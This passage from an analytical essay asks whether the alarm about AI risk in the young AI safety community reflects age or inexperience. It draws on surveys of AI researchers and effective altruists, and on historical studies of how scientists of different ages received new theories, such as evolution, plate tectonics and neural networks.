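Each of these comparisons comes from a single date, so none can separate the effects of age from those of cohort. A researcher with at most five years' experience in 2022 started in 2017 or later, when language models were improving quickly. Junior researchers may have worried more because of what was happening in AI when they started, rather than because they were new to research.

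### Timelines among AI researchers

The most careful test of seniority comes from AI Impacts' 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They estimated when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of this happening within 45 years.

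The study measured seniority by the number of years since a researcher started a PhD. Seniority did not predict respondents' timelines in an analysis that controlled for gender, citations, undergraduate region and how the question was asked (p = 0.47). If seniority made no difference, chance would produce a relationship at least this strong about half the time.

This doesn't prove that seniority has no effect. If the reported units are ordinary standard deviations, the best estimate is that a researcher one standard deviation more senior has timelines about 10 percent longer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 15 percent shorter to 42 percent longer. Applied to a forecast of human-level AI in 40 years, that interval runs from 34 to 57 years. The survey is consistent with a moderate effect of seniority in either direction, but an effect of that size couldn't turn a five-year forecast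 into a forty-year one.

Where respondents had studied and how the question was worded mattered far more. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a logically similar question, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 122 years. Comparing the timelines of young and old people therefore requires asking both groups the same question and drawing them from similar places.

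The survey also bears on the idea that young people have short timelines because they have only seen progress. Of the researchers Grace and colleagues asked, 67 percent thought machine learning had advanced faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 10 percent thought the reverse. The median career had lasted six years, so most of them were remembering the recent boom, but researchers with longer careers seem to have noticed it too.

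A poll of eminent researchers from about the same time looks like evidence that experience leads people to expect advanced AI later. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, none chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent said it would never happen.

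Etzioni did not ask junior researchers the same question, so the poll can't show that seniority made the fellows cautious. A typical respondent to the survey by Grace and colleagues, with six years in the field and a forecast of 45 years, would also have chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni also asked about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than matching human workers, and this would push the fellows' answers later at any age.

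Walsh identifies a selection problem in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field that aims to build AI as broadly capable as a person. Walsh notes that people who choose this field might be expected to think such AI is coming soon. The same is true of people who choose AI safety, whatever their age.

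### The same researchers three years later

Surveying the same people again is a better way to see whether experience changes their minds. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from a 2016 survey, and could match the forecasts of 49 people across the two surveys (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They believed that nobody had resurveyed the same AI forecasters before.

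In 2016, these 49 people gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2062, which was 46 years away. In 2019, they gave it the same chance of arriving by 2076, which was 57 years away. We would expect a shift in this direction if experience makes people more cautious about AI progress, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

The 49 may have changed their forecasts because they had gained experience or because opinion in the field had shifted. Comparing them with researchers first surveyed in 2019 could help show which. Those new respondents predicted 2060, and the full 2016 sample had predicted 2058, so opinion in the field seems to have barely changed. But the new respondents had answered an easier question. They forecast when machines would do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to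 do them, while the 49 were still forecasting when machines could do every task. If the new respondents had answered the harder question, their date might have been later too.

Zhang and colleagues also found large differences by region and question format among the newcomers. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia had timelines 49 percent shorter than those with one from North America. People who were given a probability and asked for a date had timelines 57 percent shorter than those who were given a date and asked for a probability. The second difference is unrelated to the respondents' knowledge or experience, and it means that much of what looks like a firm opinion about AI in 2060 depends on how the question is asked.

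The comparison also ends in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it can't test the opposite criticism, that experts are too set in their ways. If that were true, researchers with long experience would have been slower to revise their timelines after ChatGPT.

### Do people expect AI within their own lifetimes?

An older theory holds that people tend to predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just soon enough for them to see it. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 85 would put it about 55 years away, while a 65-year-old with the same life expectancy would put it about 20 years away. Older people would then have shorter timelines, which is the reverse of what critics say about the young AI safety community.

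Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this theory in 2012 on a collection of published predictions and did not find the pattern. The surveys of researchers don't support it either. The theory implies that more senior researchers should have shorter timelines, but Grace and colleagues' best estimate is that their timelines are slightly longer.

Many researchers have also predicted dates that they were unlikely to live to see. In Gates's interviews, 73 people said at some point that very capable AI would arrive. Of these, 40 percent thought it would take 50 to 200 years and 18 percent thought longer, although some people gave more than one answer. The interviewees were about 31 on average, so a typical one would be over 80 in 50 years. The North Americans in the 2016 survey forecast 74 years, so most of them also expected not to live to see it.

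The theory fits the AI safety community even less well. A 24-year-old who expects human-level AI by 2030 has perhaps sixty years left to live, so they could predict a much later date and still expect to see it.

### Familiarity with safety arguments

Time spent on safety arguments is different from age and from years in machine learning. In the 2022 AI Impacts data, researchers who had thought more about human-level AI, or about its effects on society, were more worried and more in favour of safety research. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked at this more closely in a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics. They rated how far they agreed with statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

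| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers were far more worried than the others, and the academics had the most experience in machine learning, with a median of about five years. This is weak evidence that alarm goes with inexperience, because most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge for people who had already chosen to work on AI safety. They were unlikely to think the risks were overstated. The sample was also very small. Ten safety researchers took part, but probably only seven answered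 these questions, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh.

People who were more familiar with AI safety ideas also tended to be more concerned. Among people who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (ways of keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of those who knew less. People more familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share subgoals such as self-preservation, were more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

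Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, but it could equally be that experts who find the subject implausible don't bother to read about it. In a small experiment within his survey, he randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and then repeated his questions. Participants' opinions hardly changed, and he could not show that the choice of text mattered.

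A few minutes' reading is a weak test of how years in the field might change someone's views. Gates wrote to interviewees five or six months after their conversations, and 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That figure relies on people's own reports to the person who had interviewed them, but an hour of argument may well change beliefs more than a short text does. If so, some of the concern among people who have worked in AI safety for a long time comes from what they learned there, and the rest from who chose to join.

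The 2019 survey of researchers, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), found a much weaker link between familiarity with AI safety and support for giving it more priority. Sixty-eight percent of respondents wanted it to have more priority. On a five-point scale, those who had worked on AI safety rated the priority it should have only about 0.4 points higher than those who were unfamiliar with it. Men rated it about 0.5 points lower than everyone else. The survey defined AI safety broadly enough to include making ordinary systems more reliable, which may be why people who knew little about the field also supported it.

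One group can be more worried than another about AI taking jobs without being more worried about AI causing disasters, which matters when comparing age groups in the general public. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with a 2018 sample of 2,000 American adults. The public considered unemployment caused by AI a more important problem than the researchers did (2.50 against 2.27 on a scale from 0 to 3), but gave slightly less importance to critical failures of AI systems (2.47 against 2.57). A 22-year-old looking for a first job has good reason to worry about automation, but we couldn't infer from a poll showing that young adults share this worry whether they expect a catastrophe.

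### Priorities within effective altruism

About 1,850 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey rated how much of the movement's resources various causes should receive. About 70 percent considered AI risks a top or near-top priority. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss tested whether these ratings varied with age, ethnicity, gender, student status, the year people got involved in EA and how engaged they were with it. Engagement was the strongest predictor, and highly engaged people gave AI risks a higher priority. Pedersen and Moss do not highlight an effect of age.

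Respondents also divided EA's resources between broad types of cause. Highly engaged people allocated 38.9 percent to longtermist causes, which aim to protect the long-term future and include reducing AI risk, while less engaged people allocated 29.7 percent. Pedersen and Moss found marginal effects for men and students, and no substantial effect for anything else, including age. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ballan likewise concludes that demographics mattered little compared with engagement.

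This analysis has an advantage over the surveys of AI researchers because it separates age from time in the movement. It can compare a 25-year-old with a 45-year-old who joined in the same year. But controlling for engagement could hide part of any effect of age. Young people may find it easier to become highly engaged, since they have more free time and can move cities for a job. If engagement then led them to care more about AI, their youth would have contributed to their views, but the difference would show up as an effect of engagement. Measuring the total effect of age would also require running the analysis without engagement.

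In the 2022 EA Survey, older respondents leaned more towards causes such as global poverty and mental health, and less towards longtermist ones. That result averaged ratings across several causes, including AI, biosecurity and nuclear war, so it may reflect how people value the distant future more than what they expect from AI. The 2024 survey did not repeat the measure, which makes it hard to tell whether the age difference disappeared or the new questions missed it.

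EA Survey respondents who gave AI risks a high priority were more likely to reject the idea that EA should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, though respondents as a whole were only mildly sceptical of deferring. The correlation could mean that the community undervalues experience, but it could also arise because some people carefully concluded that most experts were wrong about AI.

A member of AE Studio's 2024 survey team, replying to a comment on the results, split the roughly 250 EA respondents by how long they had been involved in the movement. Newer and longer-standing members did not differ significantly, at any cutoff tried, in how promising they considered work on existential risk from AI. This makes a large difference unlikely, but with about 160 people involved for at least two years and about 90 for less, the comparison would probably have missed any difference smaller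 than a quarter of a standard deviation.

Even so, people's views may have changed with time in the movement. Suppose that half of EA's newcomers grow less worried about AI within five years and leave as a result. If those who remain are as worried as the newcomers, it will seem from a survey of current members that experience has no effect. A survey would need to include former members to find the people who changed their minds.

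### How much age could explain

Even a real difference between age groups might explain only a small part of the community's alarm. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 percent of a community's members are under 35 and give a 30 percent probability of an AI catastrophe on average, while the rest average 20 percent. The average for the whole community is:

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 percent

Now suppose that only 30 percent of members are under 35, and that each age group keeps its views:

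0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 23 percent

Halving the share of young members lowers the average by three percentage points, which is the change in their share (0.3) multiplied by the gap between the groups (10 points). With no members under 35, the community would average 20 percent. So if people outside it averaged 5 percent, age would account for at most 6 of the 21 points between them and the community, and something else would have to explain the other 15.

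A wider gap between the groups would make age more important, but halving the share of young people could at most halve the average, because older members can't give a probability below zero. If all the older members gave zero, the young members would have to average about 43 percent to produce the same overall figure of 26 percent, and halving their share would lower that figure to 13 percent.

At the upper end of the range that fits Grace and colleagues' survey data, one standard deviation more seniority lengthens a forecast of the time until human-level AI by 42 percent. Someone who now expects it in five years would then expect it in about seven. If seniority affects forecasts in the AI safety community as it did among the researchers surveyed, a considerably more senior community would still have short timelines.

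These calculations assume that new older members would think like the existing ones, who chose to join a community worried about AI. People recruited from outside the community might think differently. Suppose that half of the young members in the example left and were replaced by outsiders who put the risk at 5 percent. The average would fall from 26 to 18.5 percent whatever the recruits' ages, compared with a drop of three points from changing ages alone.

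## How scientists of different ages received new theories

Surveys can show whether younger and older people disagree about AI, but not which group is right. Past scientific disputes are more useful for that because many have been settled. Researchers have used them to test Planck's principle, the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth wins less by persuading its opponents than by outliving them, as younger scientists who grew up with it take their place.

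This remark contains two claims. The first is that, at any given date, older scientists are less likely than younger ones to have accepted a theory that later prevailed. The second is that a field comes to a new view mainly by replacing its members. The first could be true without the second, for example if older scientists took three years longer to accept a theory but nearly all of them did. The charge that experienced people are too set in their ways about AI depends only on the first claim.

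Planck's own experience is a poor example of either claim. He was thinking of the reception of his early work on the second law of thermodynamics. Peter Messeri, who published a study of geologists' ages and opinions in 1988, points out that only about ten years seem to have passed between Planck's first attempts to win recognition and the general acceptance of his work. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose research helped persuade other physicists, was fourteen years older.

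### Darwin's theory and economic history

In 1978, the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues, Tessner and Diamond, tested the claim about age by looking at when British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution after *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859. Among those who had accepted it by 1869, age made no difference to how quickly they did so. The small minority who still had not accepted it after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had.

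Later writers have cited Hull's study both as confirming Planck's principle and as undermining it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) write that tests have given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories, citing Hull's study along with papers by Gorham (1991) and by Levin, Stephan and Walker (1995). That is a fair summary of what Hull and his colleagues found for most scientists, but not of what they found for the holdouts, the group Planck was complaining about.

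Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, describes a study that followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. But a study of this size could easily miss a moderate age difference between those who accepted it and those who didn't. If, for example, 12 of the 78 didn't accept it and the standard deviation of their ages overall was 12 years, a gap of less than about seven years between the two groups could be due to chance.

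Written opinions also show when scientists were willing to declare a view, which may be years after they privately formed it. A study that includes only people who lived to the end of the decade leaves out any opponents who died during it, and those deaths are part of what Planck was describing.

Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, applied the test to economic history. Cliometrics is the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past. Diamond classified a sample of 117 people as cliometricians or not, and those born later were more likely to be cliometricians. The relationship was statistically significant, but year of birth explained less than 10 percent of the variance in acceptance.

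That sounds negligible, but it could be a sizeable difference. Suppose that half of a sample accept a theory, with 65 percent of the younger half and 35 percent of the older half doing so. The share of the variance that age group explains is the square of the gap between them:

(0.65 − 0.35)² = 0.09, or 9 percent

With 117 people, a relationship usually has to explain at least 3 percent of the variance to be statistically significant. Explaining 3 to 10 percent would correspond, very roughly, to a gap of 18 to 32 percentage points between the younger and older halves. Age would then predict any one historian's view poorly, but the mix of views in a department of young historians would still be quite different from that in a department of old ones.

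Some of this difference may have had little to do with open-mindedness. Diamond notes that economic theories of how people invest in skills over a lifetime seem to predict such a difference. A 60-year-old historian who needs two years to learn statistics has only a few years left to use it, and might reasonably leave cliometrics to younger colleagues while thinking it sound. Accepting the argument that AI is dangerous takes some reading but not years of training, so the age gap might be smaller. Changing careers to work on the problem can take longer retraining, as becoming a cliometrician did.

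### Plate tectonics

Messeri's study found the opposite of what Planck's principle predicts, at least in the early years of the dispute over plate tectonics. This theory holds that the Earth's crust consists of large plates that move slowly over the mantle. Until the 1960s, most geologists believed that the continents did not move. Messeri examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who did relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s. He dated each scientist's acceptance to the year they began to assume in their work that the crust moves, and measured age by length of career.

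The few scientists who had adopted the new theory by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who adopted it in 1964, the difference was 23 years. In 1966 and 1967, discoveries about the sea floor, the Earth's magnetic field and earthquakes convinced many geologists. The gap then began to narrow, and eventually younger scientists were more likely to adopt the theory.

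Messeri's explanation is that accepting a heretical idea can damage a career, and senior scientists can better withstand the damage. Once an idea is respectable, this risk disappears, and younger scientists' greater readiness to try new things begins to show. The reception of Lavoisier's theory of oxygen followed a similar course. McCann studied papers from 1760 to 1795 and found that younger authors were more likely to use the theory, but only after 1785. The earliest converts, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier.

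Messeri based his explanation partly on the oxygen case, so only plate tectonics tests it independently. There were also few early adopters, and two or three elderly enthusiasts could have strongly affected the exact size of the age gap. Still, the early adopters were older by about twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with the view that long experience makes people less open to new ideas. Messeri allowed for differences in research interests and eminence, which might otherwise have explained the gap.

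The speed of the change is evidence against Planck's claim about replacement. By the early 1970s, about five years after the decisive discoveries, the great majority of earth scientists had accepted plate tectonics. If scientific careers last 40 years and a field stays the same size, only about one scientist in eight leaves in five years, so most of those who accepted the theory must have changed their minds. Messeri likewise concludes from a review of earlier cases that scientists have usually adopted new theories faster than one generation replaces another.

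Messeri's explanation doesn't seem to fit the AI safety community. Concern about AI risk was once an eccentric view, so by that explanation its first supporters should have been senior people with secure jobs, but the average respondent to LessWrong's early surveys was 27. This may be because young geologists depended on other geologists for jobs, while most early readers of LessWrong did not depend on AI researchers for theirs. A doctoral student in machine learning was in a position more like the young geologist's. Junior AI researchers did look more worried than their seniors in 2022, but by then Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk for several years and the view was less risky to hold.

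### Students in neural networks

The closest precedent within AI is the field of neural networks, which learn from data and now underlie most of AI. In the 1960s, researchers had high hopes for an early neural network called the perceptron. Some highly respected AI researchers then argued that the idea was fundamentally flawed, and by the early 1970s perhaps a few hundred people worldwide were still working on it. The field recovered in the 1980s and had several thousand researchers by the end of the decade.

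Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, asked who had joined neural network research before its recovery. In February 1990 they sent a questionnaire to 2,037 researchers in 35 countries who had published on neural networks in 1988 or 1989. They received 720 replies, from about 38 percent of those who presumably got the questionnaire. They classified the earliest quarter of entrants as pioneers and compared the academics among them with academics who had joined later.

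| | Pioneers | Later entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Academics compared | 95 | 282 |
| Students when they entered | nearly 70% | about 54% |
| Average age of those who entered as students | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Average age of those who entered after graduating | 34.3 | 37.0 |

These figures imply an average age at entry of about 27 for the pioneers and 31 for the later group. Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey also first got involved at about 27 on average. The comparison is loose because few of them were starting research careers, but it is not unusual for a new field to draw most of its people in their twenties.

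The survey probably exaggerates how young the pioneers were. Older pioneers were more likely to have retired before 1988, as Rappa and Debackere point out, and others may have returned to their previous subjects when neural networks were out of favour. The 95 pioneers included about 66 who had entered as students and 29 who had entered after graduating. If these losses explained the whole difference between pioneers and later entrants, the older group would originally have numbered about 56, and nearly half of them would have left while all the former students stayed. Retirement alone seems unlikely to account for that many departures, since someone who entered at 34 in 1970 was only 53 in 1989.

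A larger limitation is that everyone in the survey worked on neural networks, so it can't show what proportion of students or professors considered the field and rejected it. Even if most young AI researchers in 1975 thought neural networks were a dead end, as most of their professors did, the few who disagreed could still have been most of the pioneers.

Rappa and Debackere had expected that students might be freer to take risks because they had no reputation to protect. Messeri argued nearly the reverse, that seniority makes it safer to take risks. Both could be right if people in mid-career have the most to lose, because they have spent years on a subject but don't yet have a secure position in it. But Rappa and Debackere found that students and graduates gave much the same reasons for entering the field, except that students were less concerned about money for research.

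The pioneers differed from later entrants even when Rappa and Debackere took age and professional experience into account. The pioneers said that intellectual interest had mattered more to them, and that the opinions of leading researchers, other people's successes and the availability of funding had mattered less. They also planned to stay in the field for more than ten years, while later entrants planned to stay for two to five.

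The pioneers' answers may partly reflect flattering hindsight. They described their decisions years later, when the field had already succeeded, and few people in that position would say they had followed the crowd. If their answers are accurate, though, the important difference was whether someone depended on others' approval, and there were people of both kinds at every age. In the 2024 EA Survey, respondents who gave AI risks a high priority were also more willing to disagree with mainstream experts. Such independence helps people join a field early, whether or not the field later succeeds.

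### Being early and making discoveries

Adopting a new idea is also different from coming up with one. Wray (2004), in *An examination of the contributions of young scientists in new fields*, found that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate number of the significant discoveries in the first 22 years of bacteriology, even though one might expect young people to have had an unusually good chance then. Wray argues that scientists need to work their way to the centre of a research community before they can get the resources and contacts that major discoveries require.

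This suggests that a community of young people could be right to take up a subject and still be badly placed to make progress on it. The AI safety community is a partial exception to Wray's argument, because its donors have given people in their twenties money and access. It is unclear whether these can replace the years Wray has in mind, since bacteriologists presumably also gained skill as they moved towards the centre of their field.

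*Youth and scientific innovation* (Rappa and Debackere, 1992) quotes the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn as saying that the people behind a new paradigm have almost always been either very young or very new to the field. Kuhn is often cited for the view that revolutions are the work of the young, but a 50-year-old who has just arrived from another discipline fits his description as well as a graduate student does. If newness to the field is what matters, the AI safety community could get the same benefit from hiring experienced outsiders as from hiring young people, and would lose it as its members spent more years in the subject, even those still under 35.

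### Studying only the winners

Nearly all this research is seriously biased because it covers theories that succeeded. Evolution, plate tectonics and the oxygen theory were right, or much closer to right than what they replaced. Anyone who accepted them early therefore looks perceptive, including people who would have accepted almost any new theory.

Famous holdouts make older scientists seem more likely to reject correct theories than they are. Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory, Louis Agassiz never accepted evolution, and Harold Jeffreys resisted continental drift all his life. Historians remember their stubbornness because they were wrong, and rarely mention older scientists who just as stubbornly rejected theories that turned out to be false.

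To judge scientists properly, one needs to know how they respond to wrong ideas as well as right ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 radical ideas are right. Suppose also that younger scientists accept 60 percent of the right ideas and 50 percent of the wrong ones, while older scientists accept 40 percent and 10 percent.

| | Younger scientists | Older scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Right ideas accepted, out of 10 | 6 | 4 |
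| Wrong ideas accepted, out of 90 | 45 | 9 |
| Share of accepted ideas that are right | 12% | 31% |

The younger scientists are more open but less discerning than the older ones. Openness is a readiness to accept new ideas in general, and discernment is the ability to accept good ideas more often than bad ones. A historian who studied only the ten right ideas might conclude that the young had better judgement, because younger scientists accepted six of them and older scientists accepted four.

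If the younger scientists had accepted only nine of the wrong ideas, as the older ones did, 40 percent of the ideas they accepted would be right, and they would be better judges. The historian would still get the same result, and further research on the ten successful ideas could not distinguish this case from the previous one.

Greater openness can be worthwhile even without discernment, if missing a right idea does enough harm. In the table, the younger scientists accept two more right ideas than the older ones, but also 36 more wrong ones. Their openness is better on balance only if missing a right idea does more than 18 times as much harm as accepting a wrong one. People who worry about AI often think that ignoring a true warning would be far worse than heeding a false one. Their critics reply that false alarms can be harmful too, for instance if they lead governments to block useful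 technology.

The numbers in the table are invented, and the historical studies don't show what the real ones are. If real scientists were like those in the table, Hinton and Bengio becoming worried about AI would be much stronger evidence than a doctoral student becoming worried.

Research using large databases can have the same problem. According to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015), Packalen and Bhattacharya identified new ideas in biomedicine by finding phrases that had become common and looking up when they first appeared. A phrase that a few young researchers used in 1990 and everyone then forgot wouldn't have counted. A later study of technical fields, summarised in the Learning Planet Institute's *Quantifying the rise and fall of research fields* (2022), described pioneers as young, interdisciplinary and willing to take risks,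 but researchers counted as pioneers only if others followed them into the field.

### Ideas that failed

There is very little evidence about age and the acceptance of ideas that failed. One possible case is phrenology, the theory that the shape of a person's skull reveals their character, which people in Edinburgh debated in the early nineteenth century. Diamond lists a historian of that debate among the writers who have given Planck's principle a qualified endorsement, but an endorsement is not a count of who believed what. If young people in Edinburgh did accept phrenology more readily than their elders, the same trait that would have made them accept Darwin's theory early also led them to accept a false one.

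Diamond also mentions an unpublished test of the principle by David Levy, using the theory that rising wages push up prices. Levy's results went against the principle, but economists still dispute the wage theory, so it hasn't clearly won acceptance. Diamond himself tried to test the principle on marginal utility theory, a foundation of modern economics, but thought the result was of questionable value. The sample was small, it was hard to determine the year each economist accepted the theory, and their ages when it first appeared in 1871 ranged from 4 to 34. He had also started from a list of people who accepted the theory, so the test couldn't show how they differed from those who never did.

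Scientists may have good reason to reject a theory that later succeeds. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift decades before plate tectonics, and geologists attacked it fiercely in the 1920s. He was right that the continents had moved and that their coastlines fit together, but his account of how they moved was wrong, for many of the reasons his critics gave. A geologist who rejected drift in 1925 and accepted plate tectonics in 1967 may have judged the evidence well both times, but would appear about forty years late in a study that measured only the time until acceptance.

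Geology also offers a way to distinguish openness to new theories from good judgement about them. Some scientists explained the fit of the continents by proposing that the Earth had expanded, a theory that matched many of the same observations as plate tectonics but turned out to be wrong. A researcher could repeat Messeri's method for this theory and compare the ages of its supporters with those of the early supporters of plate tectonics. If the senior scientists who adopted plate tectonics before 1966 had mostly rejected the expanding Earth, that would be evidence of good judgement, but if they had tended to support both theories, they may just have liked the idea of moving continents.

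The same approach would work for AI if researchers chose the claims before anyone knew which were right. They could ask people of different ages and careers about several disputed claims, such as that current methods will lead to human-level AI and that AI systems will covertly pursue goals of their own, and then wait to see which turned out to be true. Some of the claims would have to turn out false, because otherwise the people who had believed everything would get the best score.

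## What happens when eminent scientists die, and what publication records show

If established scientists hold back new ideas, their fields should change when they die. Azoulay and colleagues tested this on life scientists in "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019). After an eminent researcher died, outsiders moved into the researcher's subfields and wrote some very influential papers. But the study is better evidence about established scientists than about old age, because a scientist whose standing shapes what others in the field attempt can be 40 or 80.

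Larger studies of publication records do find that scientists' habits change over their careers. Most of the changes are gradual, and researchers disagree about what some of the measures mean.

### How the study of deaths worked

Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession in the United States. They chose people who had exceptional grants, citations, patents or prizes, or who belonged to a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while they were still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61, and the youngest was 34.

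Azoulay and colleagues next defined the subfields each of these "stars" had worked in. They started with every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, which in the life sciences usually means the head of the laboratory. They then used PubMed, a database of medical research, to find other papers on the same topic as each one. Its search tool compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords, but not citations or collaborations. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields, with an average of 76 papers each by the time the star died.

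One of the stars was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died of cancer in 2003. The 72 papers listed in the database as related to his 1998 article on how yeast forms spores made up one subfield. He had been last author on 12 papers in his final five years, so he contributed 12 subfields.

Research topics grow and decline even when nobody dies, so Azoulay and colleagues also found comparisons for each subfield. For Herskowitz's yeast article, they looked for articles from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star within five years of Herskowitz's age. Ten articles qualified, including one on hepatitis C. Across all the stars, this produced 31,142 comparison subfields, which had followed much the same course as the dead stars' subfields until the deaths.

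Finally, they compared how much each group changed after the death. Suppose outsiders publish 10 papers a year in each of two matched subfields. The star in one subfield dies, and five years later outsiders are publishing 8.7 papers a year there and 8 in the other. Output has fallen in both, but the death has left the first with about 9 percent more outsider papers than it would otherwise have had. The increases that Azoulay and colleagues report are relative in this sense. In their data, activity in both groups typically peaked about two years before the death and then fell.

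This design is much stronger than a survey of scientists' ages and opinions, because a research topic's prospects can influence scientists' opinions and choice of field but rarely affect when they die. A star with a long illness might have arranged for particular colleagues to take over, so Azoulay and colleagues also looked separately at the 41 percent of stars who died suddenly. The main results held for them too.

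### What changed after a death

| Papers in the star's subfields | Change relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| All papers | +5.2% |
| By the star's past collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, in the top 1% for citations | +38% |
| By everyone else, in the next 4% for citations | +26% |
| By everyone else, in the bottom quarter for citations | −3% |

The study gives its results as coefficients from a model of proportional change, which need converting into percentages. For papers above the 99th percentile for citations, the coefficient is 0.320. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power and subtracting 1 gives the proportional change:

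e^0.320 − 1 = 0.377, or about 38 percent

Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the earlier papers, so a 20.7 percent fall in their output and an 8.6 percent rise in everyone else's give a total increase of a little over 5 percent, which is consistent with the small overall rise. The true overall effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 1 percent fall to an 11 percent rise. The change in who was publishing is much clearer than any change in the total number of papers.

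Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, followed the same pattern. Awards linked to collaborators' papers fell by about 23 percent, while those linked to other scientists' papers rose by about 12 percent.

The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but brought ideas from outside it. The number of papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield rose by about 14 percent, while the number that cited some did not increase. Papers that did not cite the star increased by 16 percent, compared with 8 percent for those that did. The newcomers also drew on more recent research.

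The new papers' high citation counts suggest that other scientists found them useful, though they don't prove the papers were right. It is less clear whether science as a whole gained, because the newcomers did not publish more in total after the death. Their papers in the star's subfields seem to have replaced work they would have done on other topics.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

Stars do not seem to have kept people out by controlling grant funding or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications and only three others edited journals, which is too few to explain the results.

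Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. If so, the deaths of the most prominent stars should have had the largest effects, and they did. After a star died, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 18 percent if the star had received more NIH funding than the median star, and by about 1 percent if the star had received less. Splitting the stars by citations gave a similar but less certain difference, with a rise of 13 percent for the more cited stars and 4 percent for the less cited.

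After a star scientist's death, the star's collaborators sometimes seem to have limited outsiders' entry into the subfield. For the more highly cited stars, papers by outsiders rose by 14 percent in subfields where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently served on an NIH panel, but did not detectably rise where more of them had. Outsiders also moved in less when collaborators held a larger share of the subfield's funding, or when the subfield's researchers mostly wrote papers with one another.

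These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because a subfield's funding and friendships, unlike a scientist's death, are not close to random. Subfields with close collaboration may differ in other ways that deter outsiders, such as techniques that take years to learn. Some of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

### Incumbents and old age

The study's findings on age do not support the claim that old scientists obstruct young ones.

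The living stars in the comparison group were about as old as those who died, and they kept ageing after the other stars' deaths. Because the incumbents in their subfields were both eminent and ageing, the main comparison can't show whether eminence or age kept outsiders away.

If old age made star scientists more obstructive, the deaths of the oldest stars should have opened up their subfields the most. Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the effect came from stars who had died younger, while the effect for older stars was small and imprecisely estimated. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists become greater obstacles simply by getting old. It doesn't prove that older incumbents are harmless, since many may already have lost influence, and outsiders may have started to move in when they expected a retirement.

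The newcomers were also not a younger generation waiting for its turn. Azoulay and colleagues describe them as "not necessarily novice scientists". Only about 1 percent of all the papers in these subfields came from people publishing for the first time, while about half came from people who had published before but never in that subfield. The newcomers could have been 35 or 60, but they all came from outside the subfield, which fits Kuhn's remark about people new to a field.

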